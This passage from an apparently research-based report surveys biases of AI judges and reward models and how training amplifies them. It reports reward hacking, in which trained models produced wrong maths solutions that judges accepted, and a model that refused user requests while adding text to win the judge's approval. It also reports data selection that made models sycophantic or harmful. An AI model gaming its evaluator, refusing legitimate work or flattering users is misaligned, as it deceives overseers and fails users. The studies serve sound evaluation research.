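A formatting score of 0.76 means that, assuming no ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version 88 percent of the time. Formatting might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

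People do reward formatting to some extent. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) covers 137,113 comparisons on a French site where people vote between two models' answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 percent higher odds of winning, after adjustment for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting. None of CALM's twelve tests covers formatting, so the improvement Lukassen and colleagues found in the 2026 judges may not extend to it.

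Studies have found conflicting results on how an answer's length affects AI judges. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length between answers for any of their 21 judges. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had judges score single answers with a detailed rubric, and most gave padded answers slightly lower scores. GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10.

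*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a strong association between an answer's length and the rank current models gave it. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Part of this preference may be justified, because longer medical answers may also be more complete, and the doctors had not finished their own review of the answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for people. By that comparison, only about five points of the preference are peculiar to the judges.

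Reward models have changed too. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model picked the correct solution to a maths problem 84 percent of the time when that solution was wordy, but only 50 percent when it was concise. Four newer reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. Their developers may have replaced a preference for length with a milder preference for brevity, which can also be a quirk.

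### Confident tone

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests the effect of confident tone by pairing wrong answers that use phrases such as "it is definitively established that" with right answers that use "it is possible that". A judge that chooses the wrong answer may have mistaken confidence for accuracy. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a related test of hiring decisions, in which models gave confident interview answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. Every model tested scored the hedged answers lower.

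These tests compare confident answers with hedged ones, so they cannot show whether judges reward confidence or penalise hedging. An earlier experiment, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), included answers with neutral wording. On instruction-following tasks, adding expressions of certainty to an answer made judges choose it less often. This suggests that the penalty for hedging may explain most of the effect, although newer judges could differ.

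### Self-preference or better answers?

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of the competing answers, but the panel as a whole also put Opus first by a wide margin.

To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote the answer from the average rank given by the seven other judges. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the self-preference is 2 places.

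All eight judges favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Opus at 0.97. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only for a ranking, the average was 1.26. The effect was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Self-preference can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to identify the right answer, so it may vote for its own wrong answer without favouring it for being its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model, and counted only the difference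 between the two results as self-preference.

On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33 percent chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 54 percent chance, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across all the experiments, this control removed 89.6 percent of the self-preference measured before. The larger Qwen models most consistently kept some bias. The models tested were older than those in Ansari and colleagues' study.

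Judging errors could also inflate some of Ansari and colleagues' figures. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place each one at 4.5 on average. That would move the two Qwen models' answers up from the 6.5 and 7.0 the panel gave them, so part of these models' apparent self-preference may be error. But error alone cannot explain the result, because random ranking would lower strong answers, and the judges that wrote the strongest ones, Opus and GPT-5.6 Terra, still favoured their own work.

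Judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open-weight models, with no judge grading its own answers. Qwen's answers were better, which mostly explained why the Qwen judge at first seemed strongly biased towards Qwen answers and the Yi judge hardly biased towards Yi answers. To account for this, the researchers compared the support each family's answers received from their own family's judge with the support from the other three judges. Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 percentage points, and the range across the four families was 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human verdicts as a control for quality did not reduce the effect.

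Newer judges can also favour older models related to them. *PRIMEAPE* reports that judges favoured related models' answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve pairings. The largest preference was GPT-5's for answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Recognising its own text

One explanation for self-preference is that judges score their own writing higher because they recognise it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges could identify their own answers, and found more self-preference on answers they identified correctly, especially in coding. But a judge may identify an answer as its own because the answer resembles what the judge would write, so this result does not show that recognition causes the preference.

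Other evidence suggests that judges do not need to recognise their own text to favour it. Models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) were poor at identifying their own writing, and telling them the possible authors barely helped. When Ansari and colleagues put the author's name on every answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. An experiment on news summaries had given early support to the idea that judges favour text because they recognise it as their own. Roytburg and colleagues repeated it with their control for judging errors and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries.

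Belief about authorship can still affect a judge's verdict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked judges to score selections that models had made rather than text that models had written, which removed differences in style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues' labels gave model names instead, and a judge may not connect its own name with itself.

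### Favouring predictable text

The other main explanation is that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict. A language model tends to assign higher probabilities to text in its own style, so a judge would favour its own answers even if it couldn't identify them as its own.

Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability on average when the answer came from a model in their own family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family on their preferences by 61 percent, but the researchers caution that this does not prove that predictability causes the preference.

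If judges favor their own answers only because they find them more predictable, the bias should disappear among equally predictable answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* roughly tests this by looking only at the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, the result was 1.48 for coding but only 1.03 for health questions. Predictability may therefore explain most of the bias on health questions but much less of it in coding.

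This mechanism would be especially important for a judge that was itself trained on AI preferences. Preference training that makes a model more likely to write a certain kind of answer also makes that kind of answer more predictable to the model. If the model later serves as a judge and favours predictable text, it will prefer those answers more strongly than it did before the training, even though nobody trained it to judge.

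### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, asked whether judges also favour models trained on text the judges wrote. They call this effect preference leakage and distinguish three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. They used versions that had only been pretrained, so the students would not already have habits from other models. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students against each other on two sets of test questions.

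The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favor their own students. For each student, the researchers average its win rates under the two judges, then calculate how far its win rate under its own teacher exceeds that average, as a percentage of the average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. For example, suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 percent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40 percent of the time when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50 percent, and its win rate under GPT-4o is 20 percent higher than that. The result for Gemini's student is also 20 percent, so the score is 20 percent. A student that is simply better wins under both judges, which does not raise the score.

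With Mistral students, the score was 23.6 percent for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9, 21.9 and 1.7 percent respectively.

The researchers then varied the relationship between judge and data, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Score |
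|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the student learned from a model that had learned from the judge, not from the judge's own writing. The judge still favoured it almost as strongly as one trained directly on the judge's writing. Whatever the judge was responding to had weakened only slightly after two rounds of imitation.

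The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, although a small classifier trained for the purpose matched answers to the right one of three students 82 percent of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing the formatting had almost the same effect. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on questions without a single right answer, such as writing tasks.

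All the scores in the table come from students that imitated complete answers. When students instead learned through DPO from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers, the score was 5.2 percent. Students therefore seem to pick up less of a teacher's style from its choices than from its writing.

### What this means for a feedback loop

Preference leakage resembles the association between ornament and preference in Fisher's argument about sexual selection. GPT-4o favors its own style when judging, and models trained on its outputs pick up that style. If one of those models became the next judge, it might also inherit the preference.

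However, Li and colleagues never used the students as judges, so their experiment does not show whether students inherit the preference along with the style. Because the judges stayed fixed, it also does not show whether a model with more of the style would rate it higher, as Lande's condition for runaway requires.

Comparing judges from different families reveals only the preferences that differ between them. A score near zero for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that the two judges have similar preferences. The self-preference measure used by Ansari and colleagues has the same limit. If all eight judges moved a long answer up by one place, the rank given by the model that wrote it and the average rank given by the others would both improve by one, so the difference would stay the same.

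In Soumik's results, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta show strong preferences for formatting. If a developer trained a model with a Gemini judge and tested it with a Claude judge, both judges would probably rate a habit of adding headings and bold text as an improvement. The judges would be more likely to disagree about a habit specific to Gemini's style, so panels of unrelated judges help mainly with quirks of a single family. To detect a shared quirk, a developer has to compare the judges with something else, such as human ratings. Human ratings reveal the quirk only to the extent that people don't share it, and people do share some of the preference for bold text.

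## How one round of training passes a judge's quirk to a model

In the preference leakage experiments, student models picked up a judge's style mostly by imitating its writing. Training on the judge's verdicts gives a model less to copy, because the judge only scores answers that the model wrote itself. The model can still pick up a quirk this way, and one round can make a habit far more common than the judge's mild preference would suggest.

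### How a small reward changes a habit

Rafailov and colleagues started from a formula for the best possible trained model. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. β is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. The formula holds because shifting a little probability towards an answer gains that answer's reward but adds to the penalty, and the extra penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new probability and its probability under the reference model. At the best solution no such shift gives a net gain, so the reward minus β times that logarithm is the same for every answer.

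A habit appears in many different answers, so its rate depends on their combined probability. Suppose the reference model ends 5 percent of its answers with an offer of further help, and the judge gives those answers 0.3 extra reward. If answers with and without the offer are otherwise equally good, training changes the odds of the habit as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.3/β)

The old odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. With β at 1, the multiplier is 1.35, and the habit rises to about 7 percent of answers. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 20, and the habit rises to about 51 percent. The table also covers two other values of β and a much rarer habit.

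| Penalty strength β | Habit that starts at 5% | Habit that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 29% |

With β at 0.1, the habit stops growing at 51 percent because any further rise would increase the penalty by more than the reward. The rise from 5 to 51 percent adds 0.14 to the average reward and brings a penalty of 0.09. A rise to 100 percent would add 0.285 and bring a penalty of 0.30, so a model that always made the offer would do slightly worse than one that had not changed.

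How common a habit becomes depends on its starting rate as well as its reward. The formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so a habit that never occurs in the reference model stays at zero. Two models trained under the same judge can therefore end up with different habits if they started with different ones.

A habit can also spread without being rewarded itself. If a model's clearest answers happen to contain more headings, a judge that rewards only clarity will make headings more common. Similarly, in Fisher's argument, the preference spreads because it occurs in the same animals as the successful ornament.

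### A preference for shorter answers

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, traced a judge's tendency to choose shorter essays from its verdicts into the trained model. Qian wanted to make a small language model's Chinese essays sound less like AI writing. The model, a version of Qwen3 0.6B, wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared pairs of essays in both orders and reached the same verdict both times on 307 of 382 pairs. In 68 percent of those 307 pairs, it chose the shorter essay.

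Qian trained on the verdicts with DPO in five runs, each starting from the same base model. The prompts asked for essays of about 300 characters.

| Run | Training pairs | Method | Median length in characters | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 237 | – |
| 1 | 89 | DPO | 151 | 83% |
| 2 | 240 | DPO with more training steps | 75 | not tested |
| 3 | 90 | DPO on pairs of nearly equal length | 121 | not tested |
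| 4 | 240 | DPO plus strong imitation of preferred essays | 173 | not tested |
| 5 | 240 | DPO plus weak imitation of preferred essays | 156 | 77% |

The lengths in the table come from a comparison under identical settings. Elsewhere in the paper, Qian gives higher medians for runs 3, 4 and 5 (170, 246 and 213 characters), but the order is the same in both sets of figures.

The formula helps explain how a 68 percent preference could lead to such a collapse. Under the usual assumption that the chance of winning depends on the gap in reward, a 68 percent win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.75. Qian set β to 0.1, so if two essays were equally likely before training and differed only in length, full optimisation would make the shorter one nearly 1,900 times as likely as the longer one. These short training runs moved the model in that direction but did not get that far.

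DPO learns from the difference within each pair, so balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not solve the problem. Run 3 used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, and the essays still became much shorter. Even among these pairs, the judge picked the shorter essay 62 percent of the time. The judge also favored a conversational style, which tends to be brief, so training on that style shortened the essays indirectly.

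Runs 4 and 5 also trained the model to imitate the preferred essays word by word, which kept its essays closer to their actual length. Strong imitation restored the most length but lost the conversational style, while weak imitation restored some of the length and kept the style.

The judge's preference for shorter essays may have been partly reasonable. The base model often repeated itself, and the judge cited repetition more than any other fault. A longer essay has more room for repetition, so a judge that penalized it would often pick the shorter essay. But an essay of 75 characters is a poor response to a request for 300.

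The same judge produced the win rates in the table, so its bias toward brevity could have raised them. When Qian counted only pairs with similar lengths, the win rate fell from 83 to 77 percent for run 1 and from 77 to 69 percent for run 5. The trained models therefore seem to have improved in other ways too, although the comparison used only 16 pairs and Qian did not confirm the result with human readers.

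### When scores rise and quality falls

A model can overdo a reasonable preference, as Qian's model did with brevity. Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher score means a better answer. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the score typically keeps improving while the actual quality levels off and then declines.

To measure this, researchers need a standard of quality that the training does not use. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the first systematic study, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. It trained smaller reward models on the gold-standard model's labels, optimised language models to score well on them, and checked the results with the gold-standard model. The gold-standard score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' score kept rising.

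They found that one simple curve describes the gold score under reinforcement learning:

gain in gold score = d × (u − v log d)

Here d is the square root of the trained model's distance from its starting point, measured the same way as the penalty, and u and v are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. If u is 2 and v is 1, quality peaks when d is about 2.7, and the gain is gone when d reaches about 7.4. Whatever the constants, the gain vanishes at about 2.7 times the d at which quality peaks.

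A penalty for departing from the reference model can keep a model from going too far along the curve, but in these experiments it did not measurably improve the model's quality at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in DPO and similar methods, whose results fitted the same curve when GPT-4's verdicts were used to measure quality. Correcting for length during training did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models allowed to move less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

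More comparisons can make a reward model more accurate, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the results fitted the square root of the logarithm of that number, a quantity that grows by only 40 percent over that range. If an AI judge supplies the comparisons, a more accurate reward model copies the judge more closely, including its quirks.

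Quality sometimes falls without rising first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, using a frozen judge to decide whether each solution was correct. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and the training did not penalise departures from the starting model. The table shows the results after 150 training steps for a model with half a billion parameters, which got 33 percent of the test problems right before training.

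| Judge | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |

Under the weakest judges, the trained model learned to write fluent wrong solutions that the judge almost always accepted. Even the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted a solution from a larger trained model that got every earlier step right but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Wang distinguishes this from classic overoptimisation because these judges accepted many wrong answers from the start, and training made such answers more common.

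Wang found little evidence that a judge fails mainly when the trained model becomes as capable as the judge. A 0.5B model under a 3B judge reached the chosen level of exploitation 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5B model under a 7B judge, even though the first pair had the larger gap in ability. The judge's skill at telling right solutions from wrong ones better predicted how far the exploitation went, but twelve combinations of model and judge were too few to settle the question.

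Wang's work also shows why a study of quirks needs a control. Training makes a model choose its most likely answers more often, so the answers it samples become more uniform. In one case, this raised the accuracy of sampled answers by 13 percentage points, while the accuracy of the model's most likely answers hardly changed. The same narrowing occurred when the reward came from the correct answers instead of a judge. A habit could become more common in the same way, even if the judge did not score it higher. Researchers who compared the trained model only with its starting point would then wrongly attribute all of the increase to the judge.

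### Judges that reason before scoring

AI judges are most useful for tasks whose answers a developer can't check, unlike maths problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied such tasks with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They used its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. Some gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained three language models against each type of judge and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

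Most models trained with judges that scored immediately eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for departing from the reference model did not prevent it either.

Models trained with reasoning judges did well under both. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then much faster. By the usual test for overoptimisation, the training had succeeded. But when the researchers read 100 answers from the strongest model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it declined users' requests and included text that led the judge to approve of the refusal.

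The same answers also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a widely used test, it preferred the trained Llama model to the test's baseline in about 90 percent of comparisons. That placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, still gave high scores after its instructions were rewritten to warn against the trick. The other two trained models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the outcome depended on the starting model as well as the judge.

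A second AI judge may therefore miss a failure because it shares the first judge's weakness. Part of that weakness may have come from training the successful reasoning judges to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model, which could have passed on its blind spots along with its skill. Models trained with reasoning judges that skipped this step earned high scores only from their own judge, not from gpt-oss-120b. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 made the same mistake.

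Testing the judges before training would not have predicted these results. A 14B judge that scored answers immediately, using a rubric from gpt-oss-120b, had an agreement score of 89.7 with that model, compared with 85.9 for the 4B reasoning judge. Yet gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the models trained with the 14B judge and high scores to a model trained with the 4B judge, even though that model's answers ignored the request. Such tests use ordinary answers, whereas training searches for whichever unusual answers score best.

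### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits can also pass between models through data that does not mention them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers gave a model a liking for a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed a stronger liking for the same animal, even though the researchers could find no sign of it in the numbers. The effect did not occur when the two models were built on different base models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5.

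In those experiments, the biased model wrote the training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a biased judge could pass on the same kind of preference by choosing between texts that an unbiased model had written. An ordinary copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge was another copy, with an instruction that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

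The researchers inferred the judge's preferences from the probabilities it assigned to the continuations, rather than from written verdicts. For each continuation, they calculated how much the instruction changed its probability. They marked the one with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. The numbers in the continuations had nothing to do with animals, so any effect had to come from which continuations the researchers marked as preferred.

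They trained one model on these labels and another with the labels reversed, then asked both multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. With DPO, the model trained on the original labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other model did on 96 percent of questions for lions, 82 percent for cats and 52 percent for pandas, where chance would give 50 percent. Training the models to imitate the preferred lists, instead of using DPO, gave 96 percent for lions, 70 percent for cats and 84 percent for pandas. In a second round with the same judge, the difference between the two models grew for all three animals with imitation and shrank for all three with DPO.

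The effect was much less reliable when the judge had the more realistic task of choosing between two lists, as Lee and colleagues' judge did with summaries. The same comparison then gave 12 percent for lions, 0 percent for cats and 34 percent for pandas, all below 50 percent, so any effect went in the wrong direction. When the judge had also been trained to like the animal, the figures rose to 84 percent for lions and 62 percent for pandas, but only 2 percent for cats. Ordinary verdicts may therefore carry little of this hidden signal, at least in a model of this size.

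Lists of numbers may carry traits only between related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer through number lists between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. For example, the Qwen model named dogs 10.1 percent of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model that liked dogs, and 5.2 percent of the time afterward. The paper also found that it could predict which traits would pass between copies of the same model. A trait was likely to transfer through the numbers if adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity could produce it directly.

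Preference data, by contrast, can carry traits between different models. *Logit-linear selection*, a method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, starts with existing preference pairs and a model given an instruction, such as to flatter the user. It keeps the pairs in which the instruction most shifts the model towards the preferred answer. In one demonstration, the selected pairs contained no Spanish, but a model trained on them answered in Spanish.

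*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied the method to Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference data. DPO on the selected pairs made several models more sycophantic, or more likely to give harmful answers, than DPO on random pairs from the same collection. A model influenced this training only by determining which human-readable comparisons stayed in the dataset, so a developer could inspect each pair and find nothing wrong.

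These experiments used deliberate selection to make the signal as strong as possible, which ordinary judging does not do. The closest counterpart in ordinary judging is a judge's preference for text it finds predictable, which would also tend to make it select answers according to its own probabilities. No one has shown that this is enough to pass on an unrelated trait.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how an odd habit spread through training, as the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. Researchers checked the model for verbal tics, and one suggested including "goblin" and "gremlin" after coming across both words several times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by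 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The habit did not seem especially worrying at the time.

Mentions of "goblin" became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to acknowledge that the world is strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin". By those figures, a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

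The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined. OpenAI does not say whether this reward came from a language model acting as judge, a trained reward model or something else, so this may not be a case of AI feedback, but the process that followed would be the same either way.

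The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. Goblins still appeared far less often in those other answers because they had been much rarer there to begin with. For instance, if a habit rises from 1 to 2 percent of Nerdy answers, the same proportional change elsewhere might be from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, which a developer who looked only at those other answers could easily miss.

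The habit could then also spread through later supervised training, in which a model imitates complete answers, because answers the model had generated during reinforcement learning were reused as examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5, and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other words the model overused. Most uses of "frog" were relevant to the conversation.

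OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop in which the reward makes the habit more common, answers containing it enter the training data, and the next model produces it more readily. But OpenAI does not report that the reward favored goblins more strongly as the models mentioned them more, so the case is evidence of amplification but not of a runaway loop.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a temporary measure, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's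 goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't cover any model trained from the start without the faulty reward.

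## Repeated rounds under a judge that is fixed or refreshed

In the example, one round of training with a strong penalty raised the share of answers that offer further help from 5 to about 7 percent. Developers often train for many rounds, and these small increases can add up until nearly every answer has the habit. How far it spreads depends on whether the judge stays the same between rounds and, if it changes, on where the new evidence comes from.

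### Selecting answers and retraining on them

People who use image generators such as Midjourney typically get four pictures for a prompt and choose one to enlarge. At least one public dataset collects the enlarged pictures, and later models may train on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled this process as a loop:

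1. The current model produces K answers to a prompt.
2. A judge keeps one of them. An answer's chance of being the one kept is proportional to e^r, where r is the judge's reward for it.
3. The next model learns to imitate the kept answers, and the loop begins again with that model.

The mathematics is the same whether the judge is a person or a model. The next model never sees the rejected answers or the rewards, but the loop still has almost the same effect as reinforcement learning. When K is large, one round changes each answer's probability as follows:

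new probability = old probability × e^r / (average of e^r over the model's answers)

This matches the earlier formula for the best trained model, with the penalty strength β at 1. Each later round multiplies by e^r again, so t rounds have the same effect as one round with β at 1/t. For example, ten rounds are equivalent to one round with β at 0.1.

A similar rule applies to reinforcement learning if the developer replaces the reference model with the latest model at the start of each round. Then t fully optimised rounds at strength β are equivalent to one round at β/t. If the developer keeps the original reference model, further rounds under the same judge change nothing after the first has reached its optimum.

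The loop runs more slowly when K is small, because the judge can favour a habit only if some answers have it and others don't. The table continues the earlier example, in which the habit starts at 5 percent and adds 0.3 to the reward, and answers with and without it are otherwise equally good.

| Rounds | Habit's rate, very many answers per prompt | Habit's rate, two answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
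| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 19% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 51% | 18% |
| 20 | 95.5% | 48% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 81% |

### Strong amplification under a constant preference

With very many answers per prompt, the habit gains 1.6 percentage points in the first round, 7.5 in the tenth and 1.5 in the twentieth. Ferbach and colleagues proved a general result that explains this pattern. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

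((K − 1) / K) × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

The variance measures how much the model's answers differ in reward. It is small at first because few answers have the habit, and largest when about half do. As the loop continues and nearly all answers come to have the habit, the average reward approaches its maximum and the variance approaches zero.

The habit's growth accelerates over the first ten rounds, but it is not a runaway, because the judge's preference stays at 0.3. With large K, the habit's log-odds rise by exactly 0.3 each round, whereas in a runaway the increases would get larger.

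The loop's end point depends only on the judge and the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the loop converges to the highest-reward answers the starting model could already give. These answers keep their original proportions, so if one was three times as common as another at the start, it still is at the end. The proof assumes that each new model reproduces the selected answers perfectly, which doesn't happen in real training.

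It also assumes that the reward has a maximum, but a judge might always prefer a longer answer. Suppose answer lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 300 words and a standard deviation of 60, and each extra word earns 0.005 reward. Under the large-K formula, the average rises each round by the variance times the reward per word, or 3,600 × 0.005 = 18 words. It reaches 480 words after ten rounds and keeps rising at that rate. Lande's equation for ornaments has the same form, with genetic variance multiplied by the strength of selection. A fixed judge can therefore push a trait very far, much as relative preferences did in Roff and Fairbairn's simulations.

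Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as planes. In each round, an image model produced 50,000 pictures, and the selection step kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that a picture showed a plane, the model was producing almost only planes within ten rounds.

In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whichever class it chose. The reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the ten classes diverged.

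### Adding original data in every round

The habit spreads less if each new model also learns from data that the judge did not select, such as text written by people or answers from the starting model. In the example, suppose 5 percent of this original data contains the habit. The habit then settles at 7.3 percent if original data makes up half of each round's training data, 21 percent if it makes up a quarter, and 64 percent if it makes up a tenth. Selection still multiplies the habit's odds by the same factor as before, but the original data pulls its rate back towards 5 percent each round.

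Ferbach and colleagues also proved a limit on how common an answer can become, however strongly the judge prefers it. If the judge chooses between two answers at a time and the selected answers make up a third of the data, no answer can ever become more than twice as common as it was in the original data, so a 5 percent habit could never exceed 10 percent. This guarantee requires the share of selected answers to be below 1/K, where K is the number of answers the judge chooses among. If it chooses among four, the share must be below a quarter. Above 1/K, the habit may still settle at a moderate rate, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

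In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence reward, adding real photographs kept the ten classes at roughly equal proportions. The average reward still rose before levelling off, so the model kept some of the benefit of selection.

### Judges that accept or reject

Many developers filter generated data with a pass-or-fail check instead of choosing a favourite. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether this filtering prevents model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train repeatedly on generated data. They found that filtering can improve a model at first, but over many rounds it draws the model towards the judge's beliefs.

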